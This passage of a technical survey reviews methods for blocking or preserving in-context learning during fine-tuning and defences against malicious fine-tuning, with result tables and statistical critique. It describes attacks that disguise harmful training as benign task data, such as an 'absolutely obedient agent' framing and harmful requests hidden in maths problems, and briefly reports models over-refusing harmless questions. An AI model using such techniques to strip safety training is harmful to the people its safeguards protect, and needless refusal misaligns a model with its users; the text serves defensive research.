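| Blocked dataset | Financial sentiment | SST-2 | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80 | 93 | 70 | 90 |
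| Financial sentiment | 31 | 80 | 68 | 82 |
| SST-2 | 71 | 41 | 68 | 88 |
| TREC | 76 | 93 | 13 | 89 |
| AG News | 62 | 92 | 71 | 21 |

Blocking in-context learning on the financial sentiment dataset lowered accuracy there by 49 points to 31%, about what guessing among three labels would give. Accuracy also fell by 13 points on SST-2, 2 on TREC and 8 on AG News.

Each test had only 100 items, so the fall on TREC amounts to two questions. Treating the two tests as independent gives 95% intervals for the fall of roughly 4 to 22 points on SST-2 and −2 to 18 points on AG News. Si and colleagues used only the best-scoring of about ten sets of demonstrations for each dataset. If they chose that set using the original model, the original accuracies are probably a little too high and the falls a little too large.

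A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of classification tests without demonstrations or with wrongly labelled ones. The 31% on financial sentiment may therefore mean that the model no longer produces sentiment labels after financial text, whether or not it could still learn from demonstrations. An extra experiment on translation suggests a similar effect. The original model's English-to-German score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 7.2 with an instruction alone and 18.2 with 16 demonstrations. After blocking, the score with demonstrations was 1.3, lower than the original model's score without them, so training had suppressed the translations themselves as well as the benefit of the demonstrations. Accuracy on the four classification tasks stayed within 2 points of the original.

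### What each loss contributes

Si and colleagues repeated the financial-sentiment experiment with some of the losses left out. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Losses used | Financial sentiment (blocked) | SST-2 | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | 52 | 34 | 38 | 67 |
| Disable and maintenance | 49 | 49 | 9 | 29 |
| Disable and utility | 50 | 32 | 53 | 70 |
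| All three | 49 | 13 | 2 | 8 |

The disable loss switched off in-context learning for the target dataset in every row, but used alone it also ruined performance on the tasks it was supposed to leave untouched. Surrogate prompts recovered most of the lost performance on TREC and more than half of it on AG News, even though the sampled texts were neither quiz questions nor labelled news. On SST-2, they reduced performance further.

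Without the surrogate prompts, anchoring activations on ordinary text did not protect in-context learning on AG News or TREC. It kept the model's perplexity on AG News within 0.01 of the original 11.25, but few-shot accuracy on the same dataset fell by 70 points. The model could predict news text as well as before but could barely classify it from demonstrations. As in Elhady and colleagues' runs, perplexity did not reveal the loss of in-context learning.

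The utility loss helped a surprising amount once the surrogate prompts were included, possibly because the maintenance loss restores only the final probabilities, which the adapter can do with large and erratic internal changes. The utility loss limits those changes by anchoring the activations, so the model has to distinguish blocked prompts from others less disruptively. Si and colleagues found that accuracy on SST-2 fluctuated during training with only the disable and maintenance losses, and they concluded that the two conflict.

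They also compared ICLGuard with fine-tuning on incorrect labels and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Fine-tuning on incorrect labels lowered accuracy by 11 points on SST-2, 11 on TREC and 64 on AG News, and DPO lowered it by 52, 27 and 68. Neither method used surrogate prompts, so the comparison mainly shows the same thing as the ablation. It only weakly supports the claim that distorted soft labels do less damage than wrong labels, because fine-tuning on wrong labels raised perplexity far more than the disable loss alone but lowered accuracy less on SST-2 and TREC.

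### Why SST-2 suffered more

Si and colleagues attribute the result on SST-2 to the overlap between its labels and those of the blocked dataset, which is also a sentiment task. The disable loss suppresses sentiment labels after financial news, so the model has to learn from the surrogate prompts to keep producing them after a film review.

The block probably spreads to words with similar meanings, because shared words cannot fully explain the effect. In the paper's list of default labels, financial sentiment uses "negative", "neutral" and "positive", while SST-2 uses "terrible", "good" and "neutral". They share only "neutral", which is never the right answer for an SST-2 review. Accuracy on the blocked dataset also mostly stayed low when the prompts differed from those used in training, which supports this explanation.

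The block does not always spread this far. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy dropped to 31% on financial sentiment but fell by only 4 points on SST-2. In LLaMA-7B, SST-2 accuracy fell by 3 points, but the block was weaker and left 51% accuracy on financial sentiment. More varied training prompts also helped, raising LLaMA-13B's accuracy on SST-2 from 46% with 10 demonstration sets to 90% with 80. Using SST-2 text in the surrogate prompts also removed the loss.

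Damage may also spread between datasets with similar text, even when they share no labels. Blocking AG News lowered the score on financial sentiment by 18 points, twice as much as blocking SST-2 did. AG News has the labels "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Science", none of which the financial sentiment task uses, but both datasets contain news. Si and colleagues do not discuss this result, which is imprecise because it comes from 100 test items.

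### AG News fails with OPT and Cerebras

The same recipe, again with financial sentiment blocked, was much less selective in the other two 13-billion-parameter models. Accuracies before and after training are in per cent:

| Model | Financial sentiment (blocked) | SST-2 | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 80 → 31 | 93 → 80 | 70 → 68 | 90 → 82 |
| OPT-13B | 73 → 17 | 93 → 86 | 56 → 59 | 78 → 30 |
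| Cerebras-13B | 55 → 31 | 89 → 81 | 41 → 40 | 77 → 37 |

(The paper lists a fall of 56 points on financial sentiment for Cerebras, but its own baseline of 55% makes the fall 24.)

AG News lost 48 points with OPT and 40 with Cerebras. OPT's 30% is close to guessing among four topics. Si and colleagues still describe the overall performance as comparable to the original models', which is hard to accept when the models can barely do one of the three protected tasks.

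They suggest that AG News resembles these models' pretraining data, because its perplexity is low, so even minor changes to the model would affect results on it. But AG News also has the lowest perplexity of any dataset for LLaMA, and LLaMA lost only 8 points even though its perplexity of 11 is lower than OPT's 26 or Cerebras's 34.

Overlap between general and financial news seems a better explanation. In LLaMA, too, AG News was the most damaged task when training used only the disable loss, and it lost over 20 points when Si and colleagues trained a soft prompt instead of a LoRA adapter. Perhaps the texts sampled from OPT and Cerebras did too little to separate financial news from other news. Inspecting those texts, or sampling more of them, would be a simple way to test this. In LLaMA, using 200 or 400 texts instead of 100 slightly improved accuracy on AG News.

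Whatever the cause, success with one model is weak evidence of success with another. Performance on SST-2 and TREC held up reasonably well in both OPT and Cerebras, so an owner who tested only those two datasets would have missed the failure. Each new model needs its own tests, which should include tasks whose text or labels resemble those of the blocked dataset.

### Later work

Several later methods control access to a whole capability instead of switching off learning from demonstrations. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) trains adapters that make a model refuse requests for a locked capability, such as mathematics. It preserves other capabilities with a KL penalty on generic text unrelated to any locked capability, and its reported performance losses on unlocked capabilities are at most 7%. *SECNEURON* (2025) encrypts the neurons that a forbidden task depends on, and *Chain-of-Authorization*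 (2026) trains a model to write out a permission decision before it answers.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closer to the maintenance loss. Peng and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B to forget facts about fictional authors, then asked about those facts with the answers supplied in the prompt. One forgetting method left Gemma unable to answer any of these questions acceptably. Peng and colleagues then added a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original on prompts containing the facts. Averaged over three forgetting methods, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.54 to 0.98 for Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 for Qwen. In some cases, the models also remembered slightly more without the context. This is good evidence that anchoring can preserve the use of a prompt in newer models, but the penalty covered the same facts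 as the test and involved no surrogate data or labelled demonstrations.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested transfer more directly in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop imitating harmful behaviour shown in long prompts. The roughly 4,000 training examples included ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which the model could solve only by following the examples in the prompt. They then tested the model on a different task, turning strings of ones and zeros into strings of "even" and "odd", with 1 to 64 demonstrations and no instructions. It performed essentially as well as before fine-tuning. The puzzles may have helped preserve this ability, but the main comparison does not include a run without them, and at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> the ability might have survived anyway.

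## Whether auxiliary data must resemble the tasks it protects

Ackerman and Panickssery's number puzzles had the same prompt format as the even-and-odd test but a different subject, so if the puzzles helped, the shared format is the most likely reason. Most other experiments on auxiliary data change the subject, format and source of the data at once, so they don't support even a tentative conclusion of this kind.

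### Three kinds of resemblance

Auxiliary data can resemble the data that training uses to change the model, which is the fine-tuned task's data or, in ICLGuard, the blocked dataset. It can also resemble a protected task in subject or prompt format, such as a list of labelled demonstrations followed by a new input.

Suppose the developer with the insurance claims wants the film-review prompt to keep working and considers four kinds of auxiliary data:

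| Auxiliary data | Resembles the insurance claims | Same subject as the film-review prompt | Same format as the film-review prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint letters to insurers, as plain text | Yes | No | No |
| Film reviews, as plain text | No | Yes | No |
| News headlines with topic labels, as demonstrations | No | No | Yes |
| Film reviews with sentiment labels, as demonstrations | No | Yes | Yes |

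If the labelled reviews preserve in-context learning on the prompt better than the complaint letters do, any of the three differences could be the reason. Comparing the labelled reviews with the headlines isolates the effect of subject. Comparing them with the plain reviews does not isolate the effect of format, because the labels also add information about sentiment.

Sometimes a developer can't change one kind of resemblance without changing another. Represent each text as a point, and let *d* be the distance between two points. For auxiliary text *A*, blocked data *B* and a protected task *P*,

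*d*(*A*, *P*) ≥ *d*(*A*, *B*) − *d*(*B*, *P*).

If a protected task *P* is 2 units from the blocked data *B*, and a filter keeps only text at least 10 units from *B*, then all of that text is at least 8 units from *P*. The filter therefore keeps auxiliary data away from the protected tasks closest to the blocked data, which are probably the ones most at risk.

### Seven sources of text for ICLGuard

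ICLGuard's surrogate prompts normally contain random samples from the original model. Si and colleagues suspected that some samples were too similar to the blocked dataset, causing the maintenance and disable losses to conflict. They tried several filters to remove such samples, and in one run they replaced the samples with real SST-2 reviews.

One filter measured the word overlap between two texts as the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, and kept only samples with an overlap below 0.1. The other filters turned each text into a vector, using either LLaMA itself or MiniLM, a small model that compares sentences, and kept samples far from the blocked data by cosine or Euclidean distance. All the filters also favoured samples that differed from one another.

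The blocked dataset was financial sentiment and the model was LLaMA-13B. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Text in the surrogate prompts | Financial sentiment (blocked) | SST-2 | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 49 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Real SST-2 reviews | 62 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Low word overlap | 50 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniLM, cosine distance | 66 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
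| MiniLM, Euclidean distance | 65 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA, cosine distance | 49 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA, Euclidean distance | 63 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

Each test had 100 items, so many of these differences could be chance. SST-2 accuracy was 80% with random samples and 93% with real reviews. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.93 × 0.07/100) ≈ 0.047.

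The 13-point gain is 2.7 times its standard error. On AG News, the low-overlap filter raised accuracy from 82% to 90%. That gain is 1.6 times its standard error of about 4.9 points, so its 95% interval includes zero.

A paired analysis might give a clearer answer for AG News, but it would need the results for each item. For a net gain of eight correct answers, an exact paired test would give a *p*-value of about 0.008 if the filter corrected eight answers and spoiled none, but about 0.10 if it corrected 13 and spoiled five.

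The table also contains 24 comparisons with random samples, so a few will look impressive by luck. A strict correction for that many comparisons requires a difference of about 3.1 standard errors, and the SST-2 gain is smaller. But Si and colleagues predicted this gain before running the test, so it deserves more confidence than a difference someone picks out afterwards. Each row also appears to come from a single training run, which adds uncertainty that the calculation leaves out.

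The largest difference came from the LLaMA cosine filter, which lowered SST-2 accuracy to 43%, 5.8 standard errors below the result with random samples. Si and colleagues conclude that text far from the blocked data generally works better, but this run is a strong counterexample, which they do not explain. One explanation, based on the distance argument, is that LLaMA's representations place financial sentiment and film reviews close together, so the filter removed the samples that would have protected SST-2. Perplexity did not reveal the damage. It changed by 3.2 on SST-2 in this run and by 3.1 in the low-overlap run, where accuracy fell by only 12 points.

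In the run with real SST-2 reviews, surrogate prompts containing film reviews also helped preserve accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 2 points on TREC and 6 on AG News, compared with 53 and 70 points without any surrogate prompts but with the same anchoring on ordinary text. These differences are far larger than sampling error. Film reviews have little in common with quiz questions or news topics, but the surrogate prompts did share the format of the tests, with 16 demonstrations before each new input.

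Auxiliary data therefore doesn't have to match the subject of every protected task. Matching made a difference only for SST-2, the task most like the blocked dataset. An owner who can obtain a little real data should probably collect it for tasks similar to the blocked dataset and use random samples for the rest.

### Text that a model writes without a prompt

Random samples performed well in another comparison too. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small model with public pretraining data, on 400,000 examples of school mathematics. They added one of three kinds of auxiliary data:

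- Context-free text, which the original model wrote without a prompt.
- Contextual text, which consisted of the original model's own answers to the mathematics questions.
- A random selection of 400,000 documents from the pretraining data.

All the runs had the same number of training steps. Accuracies are in per cent, and the general average also includes MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions:

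| Auxiliary data | Common sense (eight tests) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | General average | GSM8K (fine-tuned task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4 | 25.6 | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| None | 40.9 | 11.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Contextual | 43.0 | 14.8 | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Pretraining documents | 46.7 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Context-free | 47.0 | 23.2 | 28.2 | 29.3 |

The last row has an advantage because it shows the best result from four amounts of context-free text. That result used one sample for every two mathematics examples, while the other two sources used one for each. With equal numbers, context-free text still beat both alternatives, scoring 27.4 on the general average and 26.0 on GSM8K.

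The contextual data failed because it paired the same questions with conflicting answers. Half the training answers came from the mathematics dataset and half from a model that could solve almost none of the problems. The same conflict arises when a KL penalty compares models on the training examples themselves.

Context-free text, which the original model generates without a prompt, avoids the conflict. As with other self-generated replay, next-token loss on this text acts on average like a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. Bansal and Sanghavi apply this argument to whole texts. The penalty then covers every text the original model could generate without a prompt, weighted by its probability.

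The experiments don't confirm that this is why the method works. The argument requires samples at a temperature of 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Samples at a temperature of 0.6, which favour likely words, gave the same general average of 27.4. Bansal and Sanghavi also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so even their standard samples only approximated the model's own distribution.

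Few-shot prompts are probably rare in unprompted text, so an average over everything a model might write would give little weight to in-context learning. If one text in 10,000 looked like a few-shot prompt, a set of 40,000 samples would contain about four. The fine-tuned model could stay very close to the original on average and still handle demonstrations differently.

The poor result for pretraining documents is harder to explain. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that such documents are too noisy and varied. Nearly all of the documents' disadvantage in the general average comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where a program extracts a final answer from the model's response. The case against them depends heavily on this benchmark, since they did about as well as context-free text on the common-sense tests. Marek and colleagues, who measured loss on pretraining text, also found little difference between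 original and model-generated data.

A second experiment used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After fine-tuning on about 32,700 medical questions, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 45.0% to 35.8%. The score was 40.0% with contextual auxiliary data and 51.7% with context-free text. The difference between the two sources is uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems, which the model attempted four times each. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, context-free text recovered only 1 of the 5.6 points lost.

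Here the context-free text shared a style with the protected abilities. Even when given no question, the model often wrote "Wait" and began to correct itself. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average number of such corrections in its answers to medical questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4, and context-free text brought it back to 4.2. Text on an unrelated subject can therefore still help preserve the way a model approaches a problem.

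Shi and colleagues found that their models forgot less with answers to instructions than with text generated without a prompt, which looks like the opposite result. But their instructions were general, whereas the contextual data here reused the fine-tuning questions. Both results make sense if the harm comes from giving a second answer to a question in the fine-tuning data. Neither study measured learning from demonstrations on protected tasks. The GSM8K evaluation used five demonstrations, but training was meant to improve that task.

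### Safety data in the customer's format

Safety researchers have more deliberately varied how closely auxiliary data resembles the task it protects, but they study refusal rather than in-context learning. Refusal is easier to rehearse because harmful requests all call for much the same response, whereas the right response to a few-shot prompt depends on its demonstrations. The safety experiments still help show where fine-tuning does damage.

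*Do as I Do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) studied customers who disguise an attack as ordinary task data. The customer takes a harmless dataset, such as the everyday-physics questions in PIQA, and changes only the way the examples are presented. One version tells the model in every example that it is an absolutely obedient agent. Another rewrites each question as a command with a full, helpful reply, and a third combines the two. A moderation filter flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version, yet for six of the seven datasets at least one version substantially raised the attack success rate.

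The provider responds by mixing in safety data. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mixtures that were half safety data, comparing ordinary safety examples, the 100 longest of those, and examples that another language model had rewritten in the customer's format and style. The rewritten examples kept the attack success rate on a set of harmful instructions below 1%, compared with 5% to 84% for the alternatives.

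The format of the safety data mattered much more than the amount. When rewritten safety examples made up 1% of the data, the attack success rate on PIQA fell below 5% in most cases. Neither of the other two kinds of safety data brought it below 40% against the combined attack, even when that kind made up half of the mixture. The pattern was similar in GPT-3.5 with 10% safety data. The obedient-agent attack succeeded on 56.0% of requests without safety data, 23.9% with ordinary safety examples and none with rewritten ones.

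The rewritten examples could have worked because they resembled the customer's data or because they resembled the test prompts, since the evaluation also put the harmful requests into the customer's format. These results are therefore weaker evidence for matching the fine-tuning data than they seem. A provider defending against this attack can ignore the difference, since an attacker will naturally use the format that works. But it matters to a developer protecting unknown few-shot tasks, because users' prompts may look nothing like the fine-tuning data.

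Rewriting has drawbacks too. The provider has to convert the safety data for each customer, and an attacker could design examples that make the rewriting model produce harmful responses. Models trained on the rewritten examples also tended to refuse more harmless questions than models trained on the alternatives, though fewer than the original model, which refused 78% of a deliberately tricky set.

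### Harmful requests inside a mathematics problem

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested what happens when safety examples don't look like the attack. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, with or without 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe responses. Most of these requests were single blunt commands, like those in two of the tests, AdvBench and DirectHarm4.

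For a third test, GSM-Danger, they wrote 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for something harmful. In one, a man calculates how much beer to buy for a party and then wants a post inviting his friends to a drunk-driving contest. With a plain chat template, the attack success rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Original model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and safety examples |
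|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| DirectHarm4 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 0.25 |
| GSM-Danger | 4 | 22 | 14 |

The safety examples removed all the damage on direct requests, but the rate on GSM-Danger fell only from 22% to 14%, still well above its original 4%. With 100 requests and one run, that fall is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is unclear whether the safety examples helped in this setting. They clearly helped with another template, where the rate fell from 41% to 13% on GSM-Danger and from 46.4% to 1.3% on DirectHarm4. Protection can therefore extend to unfamiliar requests, but much less completely.

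GSM-Danger differs from the safety examples in length, directness and subject, and it resembles the fine-tuning data more closely than the other tests do. Any of these could explain the weaker protection. All 100 requests also ask for the same kind of social media post, so the test covers a narrow range of harm.

Fine-tuned behaviour seems to be strongest in the format where the model learned it, which suggests that resemblance to the fine-tuning data matters. Lyu and colleagues found that a model was generally least safe when users' prompts had the same template as the fine-tuning data. In one comparison, training and testing with a safety instruction gave an attack success rate of 18.1% on DirectHarm4. Using the instruction only at test time gave 1.1%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 33.5% to 30.0%.

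This would also explain why the rewritten safety examples worked so well, since they corrected the model in the format where the damage was greatest. If in-context learning behaves similarly, a developer should include some few-shot prompts that use the fine-tuning template. None of these experiments tests that, and Lee and colleagues' few-shot loss suggests that practice with demonstrations of the fine-tuned task alone may not carry over to other tasks.

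### Choosing examples by what the model lacks

A retest gives format matching less credit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, from mathematics to translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took the safety examples from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives average attack success rates over the seven tasks and three safety tests, in per cent:

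| Safety data | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, rewritten in the task's format | 20.5 | 17.7 | 72.6 |
| BeaverTails, selected by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, rewritten in the task's format | 6.1 | 9.6 | 30.1 |
| Aegis, selected by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

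Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding nothing. The dataset contains some poor responses, such as a "safe" one that goes along with a user who asks how to slip an insect into another person's food. Rewriting greatly improved the BeaverTails results, but for Llama3 it only brought the rate back to where it was without safety data. The rewriting model may also have replaced some bad responses with refusals, so the improvement may not have come from the format.

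Aegis gives a fairer test of format because its random examples already helped. Rewriting them lowered the attack success rate by another 1.4 points in Llama3, 4.2 in Qwen and 7.6 in Mistral. Eiras and colleagues found much larger gains. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the customer was not attacking the model, and the paper does not describe putting the harmful test requests into the task's format. If the requests were plain, the result suggests that matching the fine-tuning data helps only modestly when the test prompts look different.

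DataRx ignores resemblance to the task and looks for refusals that the model doesn't already give:

1. Collect 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with compliant answers. At each layer, average the model's activations for each group.
2. Score any request and response by how much closer its activations are to the refusal average than to the compliance average. Average this score over all layers.
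3. For each candidate safety example, score both the dataset's refusal and the response that the model itself gives.
4. Choose the examples where the dataset's refusal exceeds the model's own response by the largest margin.

One high-ranking example is a question about how to deface Mount Rushmore. The dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own response scored −0.10, a margin of 0.24. The model has more to learn from this example than from one it already refuses.

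A simpler experiment supports the idea. Zhang and colleagues took harmful requests from Aegis and paired each with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on requests the model had answered unsafely gave lower attack success rates than training on requests it had already refused. Response quality can't explain the difference, because every response was identical.

The advantage of the full method is less clear. DataRx considers only examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, which already excludes many of BeaverTails' bad examples. Another method that applied the same restriction and balanced the types of harm reached 27.9% on Llama3, so cleaning and balancing account for more than half of the improvement from 59.2% to 13.7%. A later table in the paper gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for what appears to be the same run.

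The principle could apply to in-context learning with one change. The original model already uses the demonstrations in its prompt, so comparing its answers with those in a dataset would not show what fine-tuning will damage. The developer could instead run a short fine-tuning trial, find the few-shot prompts on which the model's probabilities have moved furthest from the original model's, and add similar prompts to the real run.

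### When similar data does harm

Resemblance can also make the damage worse. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compared the data from a model's earlier safety training with the data that later users fine-tune it on. Even when the new data was harmless, fine-tuning made models considerably easier to jailbreak if the two datasets had similar representations inside the model, and less so if they differed more. Zhang and colleagues' TaskVary method follows the same logic, building its safety set from the examples least similar to the user's data.

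This seems to contradict the advice to imitate the customer's format, but the two concern different stages of training. In the first case, safety training is already over, and nothing in the new data corrects the model if fine-tuning changes the features its refusals depend on. In the second, the fine-tuning data includes safety examples, which can correct such changes as they happen. One could therefore consistently prefer dissimilar data for the original safety training and similar data for the examples added later. This is only a hypothesis, because no experiment described here varies the timing while keeping the examples the same.

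### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test for in-context learning would vary subject and format separately. The developer could fine-tune a model on the insurance claims and protect four tasks, such as sorting film reviews, quiz questions, news articles and recipes. Each task would supply auxiliary text in turn, once as few-shot prompts and once as plain text. That makes eight auxiliary datasets:

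| | Few-shot prompts | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the protected task | Labelled film reviews, tested on film reviews | Unlabelled film reviews, tested on film reviews |
| Different subject | Labelled recipes, tested on film reviews | Unlabelled recipes, tested on film reviews |

Every fine-tuned model would take all four tests, so each source, such as film reviews, would match the subject of one test and differ from that of the other three. If one source contained better text, its advantage would largely cancel out. With three seeds, the eight datasets require 24 training runs, plus three without auxiliary data.

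Every run should use the same number of auxiliary tokens in the loss, the same number of insurance claims, and the same training objective. KL divergence from the original model is preferable, because next-token loss can push the model away from its original behaviour on human text. The four subjects should be about equally unlike the insurance claims. To study the effect of resemblance to the fine-tuning data, the developer could then repeat the experiment with a fine-tuning task close to one of those subjects, such as sorting book reviews. ICLGuard worked without correct labels, so the developer could also test whether they matter by adding a version of the few-shot prompts with random labels.

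The tests also need to be much larger than ICLGuard's. Suppose few-shot accuracy is around 85% and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two conditions. With independent samples, Miller's formula gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 800

items per condition. With 100 items, the same calculation gives a detectable difference of about 14 points, which is larger than most of the effects in ICLGuard's comparison.

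Comparing in-context gaps takes still more items because each gap combines two accuracies. If accuracy with wrong labels is about 50%, detecting a 5-point difference between two gaps takes about 2,400 items with independent samples. Testing whether format matters more when the subject also matches takes about 1,600 items in each condition, even when measuring accuracy alone rather than the gap, because the test involves four accuracies. Using the same items for every measurement should reduce all these numbers.

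More items can't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 2.8 points from the seeds alone, and using three seeds per condition reduces it to 1.6. When this is combined with the sampling error from 800 items, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the chance of detecting a 5-point difference would be well below 80%. The developer would need to run more seeds or gain precision by pairing the items.

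If labelled recipes kept the in-context gap on film reviews within 5 points of the gap with labelled reviews, and plain reviews did clearly worse, a developer could build surrogate prompts from almost any text. If only labelled reviews worked, the developer would have to predict which tasks users will have and collect data for each.

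## What defences against malicious fine-tuning do to in-context learning

Researchers seldom check whether a model defended against malicious fine-tuning can still learn from demonstrations, so the effect of these defences on in-context learning is largely unknown.

### Before, during and after fine-tuning

A provider can defend against malicious fine-tuning at three points. Before fine-tuning, it can change the safety training so that its effects are harder to undo. During fine-tuning, it can change the loss or the data, for example by mixing in safety data. Afterwards, it can repair the weights before anyone uses the model. On a hosted service, the provider controls the training at all three points.

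A developer who publishes a model's weights controls only the training before release. People who download the weights choose their own data and settings, and they don't have to apply a repair afterwards. Defences applied before fine-tuning are also cheaper on hosted services because the provider pays for them only once. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a defence is fixed in advance and may fail if a customer's job runs for longer or at a higher learning rate than the provider expected.

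### Antibody

Antibody, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, acts before and during fine-tuning. In safety training, it looks for weights at which harmful answers have a high loss but a small gradient. The high loss means that the model is unlikely to give those answers, and the small gradient means that a training step on one of them changes little. The quantity to reduce is

*S*(*w*) = *L*<sub>harm</sub>(*w*) − min *L*<sub>harm</sub>(*w*′),

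where *w*′ ranges over all weights within a distance ρ of *w*. *S* is therefore the largest fall in harmful loss that a short move could achieve, roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. If ρ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 10, a short move can lower the harmful loss by about 1. If the gradient has length 1, it can lower the loss by only about 0.1.

Each update follows the gradient of the ordinary safety loss. If that step alone would not reduce *S* enough, the update also adds some of the gradient of *S*. An earlier method, Booster, always adds the same proportion of that gradient.

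During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example in a batch a weight. It first compares the probability of the example's answer with the probability of a stock refusal:

*r* = ln(*P*(answer | prompt) / *P*(refusal | prompt)).

Each example's weight is exp(*r*/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*r*/τ) over the batch, where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If τ = 1 and a batch has two ordinary examples with *r* = 2 and *r* = 1 and a harmful one with *r* = −3, their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, compared with a third each in ordinary training. The weighting works only while the model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer, so the safety training also includes a loss that keeps refusals likely after a simulated step towards harmful answers.

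The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. A moderation model judged the answers to 699 harmful requests. The table gives results in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with Antibody:

| Fine-tuned task | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.3 → 1.5 | 92.7 → 93.6 |
| AG News | 34.6 → 1.2 | 85.4 → 87.3 |
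| GSM8K | 23.9 → 1.2 | 10.9 → 15.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 39.5 → 24.2 | 61.4 → 58.1 |

On GSM8K, flattening the loss accounted for about half of the improvement in safety, and the weights and the refusal loss accounted for the rest. Protection was much weaker on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval was the most varied of the four datasets, but that run also made five times as many passes through its data, so variety may not be the reason. The fall in AlpacaEval accuracy could easily be noise, since the test had 105 items and the experiment used one seed.

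These experiments did not test few-shot learning on other tasks. The weights could also cancel the benefit of replay, because the formula compares the probabilities of whole answers, and long answers have tiny probabilities. A 300-token replay text with an average loss of 2.4 per token has a log-probability of −720, far below that of a one-sentence refusal, so its weight would be practically zero. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their derivation that answers have similar lengths. A provider that combines Antibody with replay should check that the program averages over tokens, or leave the replay texts out of the weighting.

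### Representation noising and Panacea

Defences that act before fine-tuning tend to wear off. Representation noising, a method from 2024, trains a model so that its activations for harmful text resemble random noise, which is meant to remove the information an attacker would need. In *Panacea* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with this defence on data that was 10% harmful. Its harmful output still rose as training continued, though more slowly than without the defence. Representation noising now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

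Wang, Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a repair to apply after fine-tuning. They found that adding random noise to the weights made a fine-tuned model safer, but the strongest noise also reduced its task accuracy to 0.7%. Panacea replaces the noise with a perturbation that it computes during fine-tuning:

1. Calculate the gradient of the task loss *g* on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Calculate the gradient of the harmful loss *h* on a batch of the provider's own harmful examples.
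3. Set the perturbation to ε = ρ∇*h*/‖∇*h*‖, a move of length ρ in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest.
4. Update the weights *w* to lower *g*(*w*) and to increase the rise in harmful loss, *h*(*w* + ε) − *h*(*w*).
5. After the last update, add the final ε to the weights.

In two dimensions, if ∇*h* = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.5, the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4) and raises the harmful loss by about 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Panacea favours a steep harmful loss because the slope makes the final perturbation more effective, whereas Antibody flattens it so that an attack has smaller gradients to follow. The two methods would probably counteract each other if a provider combined them.

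Across several proportions of harmful data, Panacea lowered average harmful output by up to 21.2% compared with standard safety training, and accuracy on the fine-tuned task rose by 0.4%. Panacea's objective doesn't guarantee this accuracy, because it measures the task loss at *w*, before the perturbation, and it protects other tasks even less.

Wang, Huang and colleagues evaluated the models on harmful output and fine-tuned-task accuracy, neither of which measures in-context learning on protected tasks. The perturbation could weaken in-context learning if the same weights help the model comply with harmful requests and follow demonstrations. A provider could easily check this by running the arbitrary-label test with and without the perturbation.

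### Training against longer simulated attacks

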